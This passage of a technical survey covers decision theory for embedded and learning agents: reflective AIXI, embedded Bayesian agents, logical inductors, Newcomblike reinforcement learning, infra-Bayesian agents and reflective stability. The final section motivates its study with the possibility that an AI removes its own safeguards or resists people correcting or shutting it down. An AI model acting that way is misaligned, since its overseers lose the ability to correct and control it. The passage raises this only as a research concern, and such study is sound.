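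Jan Leike and colleagues found a large set of this kind in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their hypotheses are environments computed by programs that can query a reflective oracle. Such a program can also compute the best policy for an agent with these hypotheses, so the set includes environments that contain other equally powerful agents. This agent is known as reflective AIXI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the proofs and uses them to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

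### Predicting one's own mistakes

Reflective AIXI can predict other agents like itself, but it still plans its own actions without predicting them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the difference with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, because each time it would plan to behave properly.

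Wyeth's alternative, *self-reflective AIXI*, uses a reflective oracle to assign probabilities to the whole sequence of actions and observations. At each step it chooses the action a that maximises

E[discounted future reward | history so far, a].

This agent chooses only its next action and predicts the later ones, so it can learn that it malfunctions in certain rooms.

Wyeth illustrates a drawback of self-prediction with an example called "sink or swim". An agent wants to reach another island and could easily swim there. Once in the water, though, it could also choose to sink, and it isn't certain that it would swim. It may therefore never jump in and never learn that it would have swum. An agent that planned the whole sequence would jump, but it could not allow for its own malfunctions. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but later marked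 the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

Wyeth also asks what happens if such an agent reads its own source code and becomes almost sure what it will do. The agent gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so the expected values of the actions it doesn't expect to take are always defined. How the agent behaves when learning pushes some of these probabilities very close to zero is still an open problem.

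### Universes that include the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of agents that predict their own actions with probabilities. It defines a *universe* as a probability distribution over histories, which are alternating sequences of the agent's actions and its percepts (observations and rewards). A universe therefore describes both how the agent behaves and how everything else responds.

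An *embedded Bayesian agent* starts with a prior weight w(λ) for each universe λ in some class. It predicts with the weighted average

ρ(h) = Σ w(λ) · λ(h), summed over the universes λ,

where h is a history. An ordinary Bayesian agent updates its weights only on percepts, but this one also updates on its own actions:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

The agent's action is thus evidence about which universe it lives in, including what other agents there are like. When it compares its options, it uses the weights it would have after taking each one.

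Let υ be the true universe, which includes the agent itself. In this setting, the grain-of-truth condition is that for some constant C above zero,

ρ(h) ≥ C · υ(h) for every finite history h.

This holds whenever υ is in the class and has positive weight. The agent's predictions about the entire future then converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The expected total prediction error is at most log(1/w(υ)), so if υ has a prior weight of 1/1,024, the expected error is at most 10 bits. The difficulty is that υ depends on the prior, since an agent with a different prior would act differently and the true universe would then be different.

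Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition in two ways, with reflective oracles and with a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*. In the new construction, programs can query an oracle about whether ρ gives the next bit of a history a probability above p. Because ρ is an average over these programs, the oracle's answers help determine ρ. They prove that for every universal prior that a program can approximate from below, there is an oracle whose answers are correct for the ρ that results from them. As before, the oracle's answers are random only when the probability is exactly p.

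The inductor leaves out programs that get stuck, whereas a reflective oracle assigns their missing probability arbitrarily. The tradeoff is that all the agents must share a single prior, and a program can consult the oracle only a limited number of times for each bit of output, so agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which an agent with a fixed planning horizon has a grain of truth but never reaches the policy that is best by its own beliefs. Agents avoid this if their horizon keeps growing and their approximations keep improving.

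### Embedded equilibria

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, every agent follows a policy that is best according to its own beliefs when it treats its actions as evidence, and those beliefs give the right probabilities for what actually happens. In the ε version, the probabilities may be off by up to ε.

The main convergence theorem covers repeated games in which every agent sees every action. Suppose each agent follows the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, has a grain of truth, and gives every possible history some positive probability. Then for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the agents are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. A similar theorem holds when agents have private observations, but the equilibrium must then allow for correlations among their observations.

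The equilibrium is called "subjective" because the agents may disagree about what would happen if one of them acted differently. In a plain *embedded equilibrium*, they evaluate such deviations with a shared distribution over how their policies might be related. Agents that all start with the same ρ come close to this second kind of equilibrium.

### Why twins cooperate

Suppose two of these agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round. The agents are identical, but they don't know this. Each assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and 1 − α to the other having a policy drawn independently from the same prior over policies.

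Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior defects in every round so far against an opponent that does the same. After a run of mutual defection, the two hypotheses have these weights:

- exact copy: αm
- independent policy: (1 − α)m²

The copy hypothesis gains ground because it needs only one policy to have defected throughout, whereas the other needs two. The probability of a copy is now P = α / (α + (1 − α)m). If c is the chance that an independent opponent cooperates next, the expected payoffs are

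- cooperate: 2P + 2(1 − P)c
- defect: 1 + 2(1 − P)c

The difference is 2P − 1, so the agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. In terms of the prior, this happens when α exceeds m/(1 + m).

Suppose α is 0.2. At the start m is 1 and α is below the threshold of 0.5, so both agents defect. Their identical moves then count as evidence that they are copies. Once m falls below 0.25, both switch permanently to cooperation. But if the prior over policies gives a probability of 0.25 or more to defecting forever, m never falls that low and they defect in every round. Both outcomes satisfy the definition of an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, so whether the twins cooperate depends on the prior.

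Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours a large α, because the description of a universe with two copies of one agent is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents. They also prove that a prior based on program length always correlates an agent's policy with its environment. But the theorem doesn't determine how strong the correlation is in a particular game, which depends partly on the programming language used to measure length.

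An ordinary Bayesian agent can also learn to cooperate here if one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies its move, though it would then falsely believe that its cooperation causes the other's. Wyeth likewise finds that, with reflective oracles, it makes little difference whether an agent has one joint distribution or separate beliefs about itself and its environment, because the two sets of predictions stay within a constant factor of each other. But a constant factor amounts to a difference in starting weights, which can decide between cooperation and defection in the twins case.

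### Actions the agent is certain not to take

As the twins keep cooperating, the probability they assign to defecting shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the payoff conditional on defecting is 0/0, which is undefined. EDT has the same problem with a program that knows its own choice.

Meulemans and colleagues define the missing value as a limit. They take a sequence of beliefs that approaches the agent's final beliefs, with every action given some positive probability, and find the limit of the conditional probabilities. For the twins, they let both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. The probability that the other twin defects, given that the agent does, is ε/ε = 1 however small ε becomes. Defecting is therefore worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2, so the agent cooperates.

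A different series of beliefs can reach the same limit but make defection the best response. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to defecting alone, with a negligible chance of the other outcomes. As ε shrinks, the agent again becomes certain of mutual cooperation, but defecting is now worth 3 because the other player would almost certainly cooperate. A learning agent's prior and history determine which series applies, but its experience of cooperating doesn't show that this series is the right one.

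In the general setting, where agents must also learn what their rewards are, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent that believes any departure from its routine would be catastrophic never departs, so it never finds out that the belief is false. Embedded agents may be especially prone to this, because they can also treat a departure as evidence that they live in a bad universe. Exploration could correct such beliefs, but random exploration can also damage the agent permanently.

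### The evidential rule and its cost

All these agents follow a form of EDT. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives two ways to extend EDT to a sequence of choices. An *action-evidential* agent conditions on the action it is about to take, while a *policy-evidential* agent conditions on the whole policy it will follow. Meulemans and colleagues use the action-evidential form because it is easier to formalise and closer to how current AI models make predictions. Their agents also plan later actions, conditioning on each in turn, whereas Wyeth's agent plans only the next one.

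Meulemans and colleagues say that their theory does much of what FDT is meant to do, but without using logical counterfactuals. The agent is uncertain which program it is and treats its action as evidence about that, so it doesn't have to suppose that a known computation had a different output. This reasoning works in the twin prisoner's dilemma. But as in EDT, the agent updates on what it observes, so it would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

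Nobody can build these agents as defined, because they need unlimited computation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this requirement as the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and the embedded agents share it. Meulemans and colleagues add that any practical approximation will probably lack a grain of truth, and that nobody knows how badly the results degrade without one. They also assume that all the agents consult the same oracle, whose answers are consistent from the start, so the agents never have to work out for themselves how to predict one another.

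### Logical induction

A real agent can't ask an oracle for the result of a long calculation, so it has to act while uncertain about it. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, standard probability theory doesn't allow for this *logical uncertainty*. Soares and Fallenstein had suggested that a theory of logical uncertainty might make sense of logical counterfactuals, but no satisfactory theory existed when they wrote.

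Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences in *Logical Induction* (2016). It works like a betting market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price serves as the sentence's probability. Each day, a theorem prover adds to the list of proved sentences, and programs called traders buy and sell shares.

The standard argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Avoiding every Dutch book would require knowing every logical truth, so Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no trader running in polynomial time (a standard definition of efficiency) can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. They give an algorithm that sets prices to meet this condition, and show that many desirable properties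 follow. For instance, if an efficient program can detect a pattern in which sentences turn out to be true, the prices must eventually reflect it, often long before any proof appears.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and that its guarantees hold only in the long run or in the limit. It also doesn't make decisions. Demski and Garrabrant later called it an early attempt.

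### What the agent never tries

The obvious way to build an agent from a logical inductor is to have it take the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this can fail, starting with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose one trader begins with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 bill and nothing if it takes the $10 bill. The agent uses the resulting market prices as its probabilities, so it takes the $5. The first bet was correct, and the second is void because its condition was false. The trader has lost nothing, so it can repeat both bets every round, and the agent takes the $5 forever.

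A reader suggested adding traders who bet on every action, so that the market always gives each action some minimum probability. But the bad bets are still void whenever the agent doesn't take the action, so the trader who makes them loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes.

Random exploration makes this happen, and the agent learns to take the $10 almost every time. But exploration can mislead the agent, as with the security guard, if a predictor can foresee its deliberate choices but not when it will explore. Suppose a predictor as powerful as the agent assigns a probability to the agent taking the $5. The agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times that probability. If the agent takes the $5 in 99 percent of rounds, the predictor's probability is 0.99 in every round, so the agent gets $104 when it takes the $5 and $109 when it explores and takes the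 $10.

The agent learns that taking the $10 earns it $5 more, and switches. The predictor notices the change and lowers its probability to 0.01, so the agent's average falls from about $104 a round to about $11. The agent never connects the loss with its own choice, because exploring doesn't affect the prediction. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

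### Staying updateless about a calculation

The second obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee the exploration. Suppose a bit b is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent has learned its value but the predictor has not. The agent again chooses between $5 and $10. When b is 1, the agent also gets $100 if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had b been 0.

The best policy is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1, which averages 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50. But when b is 0, the agent has no $100 to gain, so it takes the $10. When b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0, so it takes the $10 again and ends up with $10 in either case.

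This is a form of counterfactual mugging, and the post argues that such cases are common. People who don't know a secret may refuse to say so, even though refusing hurts them somewhat socially, because if they always admitted not knowing, their silence at other times would reveal that they did know one. Poker players often face similar choices.

UDT would solve the problem by choosing a policy using the probabilities the agent had before it learned b. A logical inductor has no suitable prior to return to, because its prices on a given day come from the trading up to that day, not from conditioning one original distribution on what it has since proved.

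Bayesian logical induction, a proposed repair, represents the inductor's beliefs as a single prior over the results of computations, which the agent conditions on each result as it obtains it. The agent could then choose its policy by that prior and take the $5 when b is 0. It would still have to decide which calculations to leave open, as in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of π, and the repair wouldn't give it evidence about actions it never takes.

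## Learning when the environment responds to the agent's policy

Another approach to Newcomb's problem is to let an agent face the same kind of problem many times and see what it learns to do from its payoffs. The agent doesn't need a theory of what would have happened if it had acted differently. But it can still settle on a bad policy if its payoffs depend on the policy as well as on each act.

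### Newcomblike decision processes

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, generalise this to *Newcomblike decision processes*. Write π for the agent's policy, which here gives the probability of each action in each state. The transitions and rewards,

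T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π),

may now depend on π as well as on the action a that the agent actually takes in state s.

Their example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so careful driving looks good in this trial because it prevents accidents and lengthens journeys only a little. But once many cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut in front of them, which makes journeys much longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The trial doesn't show this because it measures the effect of driving carefully on a given day, not the effect of a policy of always driving carefully.

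In their version of Newcomb's problem, the small prize is 5 and the large one is 10. The agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with that probability. The expected rewards are

- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole: p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Whatever p is, taking both boxes gives 5 more reward than taking one. But the policy's average reward rises with p, so the best policy is to take one box every time.

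The predictor here knows the agent's probabilities but can't foresee the random draw. If it predicted the act itself with a fixed accuracy, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process, and a standard learner could learn to one-box. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly and people who know its code can still work out the probabilities.

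### Where a learner can settle

A value-based learner estimates the future reward from each action in each state and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent converges to a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. The theorem assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate and that it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent settled on a policy that was not ratifiable, it would eventually estimate that some other action was better and change its policy.

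The only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem is always to take both boxes. A learner that keeps exploring can therefore settle only on two-boxing, which gives an average reward of 5, even though one-boxing would give 10. A learner that stops exploring might settle on one-boxing, but only because it no longer finds out that taking both boxes would give a higher reward.

A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent who draws moves from the agent's policy. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, so the agent could settle on B and get half the reward it would get from always choosing A.

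### Learning that never settles

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the transitions and rewards vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In their version of Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and gets 10 for avoiding Death and nothing otherwise. Death knows the probability that the agent will choose each city. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. But a common kind of learner takes the action with the highest estimated value except when it explores, so it never mixes the two cities evenly and can't converge.

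Other learners raise an action's probability smoothly as its estimated value rises, and become more decisive over time. In simulations of a similar problem, they reliably found the right mixture if they became decisive slowly enough. However, Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions where even these learners almost surely never converge. They suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, when a loss scores -10 and a win scores 1. In their simulations, agents that explored at a fixed rate kept switching between moves, in longer and longer cycles.

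These results cover only simple value-based learners. An agent could instead learn the expected reward of whole policies, which would in principle avoid the problem. It is not yet known whether this is practical.

### Agents that test what hypotheses promise

A logical inductor can go on taking a $5 bill forever because nothing tests the belief that the $10 bill is worthless. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, make testing part of the definition of rationality. Their agent faces a sequence of choices. Each time, it picks an option, states an estimate eₜ of its reward, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. A *bounded rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

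1. Its estimates are not too high on average: in the long run, the average of eₜ − rₜ is at most zero.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendation. Over these tests, the sum of rₜ − hₜ must fall towards minus infinity.

The agent can therefore keep rejecting a hypothesis only if following it keeps yielding less than the promised reward. Suppose the $10 bill is worth 1 and the $5 bill 0.5. Taking the $10 bill always yields 1, so the agent can reject the hypothesis "take the $10 bill and get 1" only finitely often. From then on the agent's estimate must be 1, and since the agent can't overestimate its rewards on average, it must take the $10 bill almost every time.

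The same argument applies to any option that the agent can efficiently recognise as guaranteeing some reward. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that their agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. This requires that one-boxing pays well whenever the agent does it, which is true if the predictor forecasts the act itself. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities, so it may leave the box empty in a round when the agent takes one box.

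The theory also covers a problem that an agent with perfect logical knowledge couldn't face consistently. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose the first option would switch to the second, which contradicts what it knew. A bounded rational inductive agent learns to choose the first. It gets 0.5 less in every round than the other option would have given, but so would any deterministic agent. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this comparison by not defining rewards for options the agent doesn't take.

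They construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The winner determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that bids 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. The total paid out per round shrinks to zero, but each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so even a bankrupt hypothesis gets further tests. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

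When two of these agents play each other, they can converge on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. But they can also converge arbitrarily close to any other outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. The theory therefore allows cooperation without predicting it, and all its guarantees hold only in the long run.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

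Bayesian learners need a grain of truth, and the known ways of supplying one require unlimited computation. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, relaxes this condition by allowing a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Suppose an agent sees a sequence of bits in which every second bit is a fair coin toss and another agent chooses the rest. A single hypothesis can contain every probability distribution in which every second bit is a fair coin toss, so the learner does not have to guess how the other agent chooses.

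In the simplest case, a hypothesis is a *credal set*, which *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* defines as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its distributions. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set. For example, if one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, the agent plays the second because its lowest possible payout probability is higher.

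An agent that applies this rule carelessly takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the set simply allows the opaque box to be full or empty, the worst case is an empty box, and taking both boxes then yields $1,000 rather than nothing. The hypothesis must also specify that the forecast matches the agent's policy.

Early versions did this with the "Nirvana trick", which gives the agent an infinite reward whenever it acts against the forecast, so the worst case never includes a wrong forecast. In newer versions, the probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the missing probability represents the chance of a logical contradiction. A contradiction counts as a loss of zero, which is the best possible result because losses are never negative.

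Let the loss be the share of $1,001,000 that the agent fails to get. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the losses are

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.001 | 0 (contradiction) | 0.001 |
| Take both boxes | 0 (contradiction) | 0.999 | 0.999 |

so the agent takes one box.

The same method works for counterfactual mugging, where the agent can pay $10 on heads in order to receive $100 on tails. The loss is 1 for paying $10, 0 for receiving $100, and 0.909 for neither.

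- If the policy is to pay, a correct forecast gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A wrong one gives a contradiction on heads and 0.909 on tails, or about 0.45 on average. The worst case is 0.5.
- If the policy is to refuse, a correct forecast gives 0.909 on both heads and tails, so the worst case is 0.909.

The agent pays, although agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse. It also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, where EDT pays.

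### Disambiguative decision theory

In 2025 Kosoy stated the decision rule behind these calculations separately and named it *disambiguative decision theory* (DDT). An outcome is a whole history of observations and actions, and it is consistent with a policy if every action in it is the one the policy would choose at that point. Let Θ be the agent's set of distributions over outcomes, including those with missing probability, and let L(o) be the loss from outcome o.

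Under DDT, the agent chooses the policy π that minimises the maximum, over all θ in Θ, of Σ θ(o) · L(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o consistent with π.

FDT needs a logical counterfactual for each policy, which is a distribution over outcomes. DDT needs only the set Θ, which an agent could in principle learn from experience. To compare the two, Kosoy assumes FDT's distributions are given, forms Θ from all of them, and treats FDT's choice as correct.

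Whether DDT makes the same choice depends on whether the problem is *pseudocausal*, meaning that what happens doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that never occur. Formally, a problem is pseudocausal if two policies lead to the same distribution over outcomes whenever they differ only in situations that have probability zero under one of them. Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are all pseudocausal.

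A weaker condition is that the problem is *stable*, meaning it has a best policy π* such that every policy π that differs from π* only in situations that never arise under π is also a best policy. Kosoy's theorem is that for every stable problem there is a number N such that DDT and FDT agree if the agent faces the problem at least N times.

### The box the agent never sees full

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes isn't stable in the full-box variant, where the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to a full large box. This example assumes a perfect predictor and an agent that takes both boxes if the large one is empty.

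- If the agent would take one box on seeing it full, a correct forecast gives a loss of 0.001. Under a wrong forecast, the large box is empty and the agent takes both, as it would under either policy. There is no contradiction, and the loss is 0.999.
- If the agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one full, a correct forecast gives a loss of 0.999. A wrong one gives a contradiction.

Both policies have a worst case of 0.999, so DDT is indifferent between them, although one yields $1,000,000 and the other $1,000. Repeating the problem doesn't help, because an agent that always sees an empty box never gets a chance to contradict the forecast.

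Noise does help. Suppose that 1 percent of the time the predictor fills the box even when it forecasts that the agent would take both. An agent that would take one box now has a 1 percent chance of contradicting each wrong forecast. With a single round, both policies still have a worst-case loss of 0.989. Over two rounds, the worst average loss falls to 0.99² × 0.999 = 0.979 for one-boxing and stays at 0.989 for two-boxing. Over 1,000 rounds, one-boxing does worst when about 100 forecasts are wrong. The chance of contradicting none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so the average loss is about 0.04.

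### A first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind in May 2026 (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). The agent handles only stateless problems, in which no round affects the next, with a finite number of possible outcomes.

The agent stores its beliefs as a finite set of evaluators. Each evaluator consists of a scaled probability distribution λμ and a constant b, and gives a reward function f the value λE_μ[f] + b. The agent considers a grid of policies, scores each by the lowest value any evaluator gives it, and follows the policy with the highest score. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent adds their expected value to b instead of discarding them as Bayesian updating would, so that its later choices stay consistent with the plan it preferred at the start.

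With a single evaluator, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one in four standard problems with two slot machines. Aryal and colleagues then tested it on Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. If the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + 1 − α. The average payoff is

10[(2α − 1)p + 1 − α] + 1 − p,

which rises with p when α is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent took one box above this threshold and both boxes below it. But it knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn, and an ordinary calculation of each policy's expected payoff would have given the same answer.

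Their main comparison does involve learning. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying machine occasionally costs the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which machine pays more, but takes the worst case over whether the world is risky. Regret is the expected reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world.

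| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior. Compared with a Bayesian agent that has an accurate prior, it does no better when most worlds are risky and much worse when most are safe. The wrong prior is also extreme. The regret figures imply that an informed agent playing the better-paying machine gains 0.4 per play in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian agent that knew which machine was which would avoid the better-paying one if it gave the risky world a probability above 4 percent.

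Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that they have not yet extended the design to large sets of hypotheses or multi-step decisions.

### Objections and replies

One critic of infra-Bayesianism argued that the Nirvana trick doesn't explain why wrong forecasts should be ruled out if the designer has to rule them out by hand. Kosoy replied that newer versions don't need infinite rewards, and that the theory should be judged by what its agents can learn. Ordinary reinforcement learners fail to reach the best payoff in some repeated Newcomblike problems, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the problem is pseudocausal. The designer still has to include hypotheses in which forecasts match policies, but the agent can learn from experience whether to rely on them. Kosoy acknowledged at the time that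 this described a goal more than a practical algorithm. Appel and Kosoy have since proved regret bounds for a general class of such problems, using an algorithm that forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does.

Worst-case choice can also make an agent too cautious, as in the mostly safe worlds of Aryal and colleagues' experiment. The agent considers only the worst case that its hypotheses allow, so its caution depends on how much they leave open. An agent could minimise worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss. Proponents of infra-Bayesianism answer that this doesn't combine well with learning, because in general Markov decision processes an agent would need an infeasible amount of data to keep such regret low.

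Kosoy doesn't see the need for repetition as a serious drawback, since any learner needs some. Kosoy expects nearly unstable problems to need more repetition. If the noise in the transparent-box problem is one in a million, the worst case for one-boxing stays close to that for two-boxing until the number of rounds approaches a million. A learner that only approximates DDT could easily miss such a small difference. Designers who worry about a single decision at a critical moment also get little reassurance from the theorem.

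Kosoy thinks that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed on problems that aren't pseudocausal, such as the full-box variant without noise. A learner should abandon a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis ruled out, so it can't also keep following the policy it derived from that hypothesis for that situation. Kosoy would therefore make pseudocausality part of the definition of a fair problem. The critic expected more of a learning agent, and Kosoy answered that there is probably a proof that no agent can meet that expectation.

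Oddly, adding the same constant to every loss can also change DDT's choice, as Kosoy points out. In a single round of the transparent-box problem with 1 percent noise, DDT is indifferent between the two policies. If every loss is 1 higher, the worst case is 1.979 for one-boxing and 1.989 for two-boxing, so DDT prefers one-boxing. This happens because a contradiction still counts as zero loss, which makes it more attractive when the real losses are larger.

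Kosoy suspects that this is an unavoidable consequence of learning, which requires bounded losses, but hasn't yet given an argument for it. As the constant grows without bound, DDT approaches an idealised version that doesn't depend on the constant and chooses correctly in every stable problem without repetition. But this version can change its choice abruptly when a probability goes from zero to slightly above zero. In the transparent-box problem, for example, it is indifferent when there is no noise and prefers one-boxing when there is any. An agent can't learn from any amount of experience that a probability is exactly zero, so Kosoy thinks the idealised version is incompatible with learning.

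## Whether an agent would keep its own decision procedure

A learning agent changes its policy with experience, but its learning rule normally stays the same. An agent that can edit its own code could replace the rule too. A decision procedure is *reflectively stable* if an agent that uses it would not choose to replace it.

Demski and colleagues put this in terms of trust, where an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that other agent. A procedure is stable if an agent that uses it trusts itself at later moments. Researchers also call this stability *tiling*, because the agent's properties repeat over time like tiles on a floor. Stability depends on which modifications are available and which problems the agent expects. No procedure is stable if the agent expects to be paid a million dollars to delete it, so every theorem about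 stability needs some fairness condition.

The question matters for safety because an AI might remove its own safeguards. Abram Demski argues in a funding proposal that if an AI would do so given the chance, its makers are in effect fighting it. The same definition of trust covers a person deciding whether to rely on an AI, and an AI deciding whether to let people correct it or shut it down.

### A CDT agent that expects Newcomb's problem

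Suppose it is 1 March, and a CDT agent expects two predictors to offer it Newcomb's problem on 1 July. One predictor copied the agent's code on 1 February and has already either filled its opaque box or left it empty. The other will copy the code on 1 June. Both predict perfectly, accounting for any changes the agent will make to itself.

The agent considers editing its code on 1 March. If it edits itself to take one box, this will cause the June predictor to fill the box, so with that predictor the edit is worth $1,000,000 and leaving the code alone is worth $1,000. The edit comes too late to affect the February predictor's box, so under CDT two-boxing with that predictor is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. The agent therefore writes a program that takes one box only if the predictor copied its code after 1 March.

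| | Copied on 1 February | Copied on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| CDT without any edit | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The program CDT writes on 1 March | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A program that has always taken one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

So CDT isn't reflectively stable, and the procedure that replaces it doesn't one-box in every Newcomb problem. Timing matters in the same way in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agent's twin was copied from it in February, and neither can read the other's code, each treats the other's edits as beyond its influence and plans to defect. But the agent would edit itself to cooperate with copies that will be made in June.

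An EDT agent has no need to edit itself for Newcomb's problem, but it does for XOR blackmail, where a policy of refusing loses less on average than a policy of paying. An EDT agent that foresees the blackmail would rewrite itself to refuse.

### Ordinary precommitment

A causal decision theorist can reply that this is not a fault in CDT. Editing the code in March and taking the boxes in July are different acts, and CDT evaluates each by its effects. Similarly, Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew what he would do when he heard the Sirens, and few people think this shows a flaw in his reasoning.

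Economists call the general problem *time inconsistency*. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed a central bank that wants people to expect low inflation. Once people have set wages and prices on that expectation, the bank can gain by letting inflation rise. People foresee this and expect high inflation from the start. In 1982 Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter pointed out that the bank's problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. On this view, standard theory gives one correct answer beforehand and another at the time, and the remedy is a way to make binding commitments.

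The comparison with Odysseus is weak, because the Sirens would change what he wants, whereas the CDT agent wants money throughout. The central bank is a better comparison, since its aims don't change either.

But a designer has to decide what code will be running in July. If CDT recommends in March running a different program by then, the designer still needs to know what that program is. Precommitment also helps only with problems that the agent foresees in time. A threat to retaliate, for instance, deters attackers only if they expect the agent to carry it out, but after an attack, retaliating may only make the agent worse off. A CDT agent that didn't bind itself beforehand will then back down. A UDT agent follows the commitment it would have wanted to make if it had considered the situation in advance, so it doesn't need an earlier opportunity to commit.

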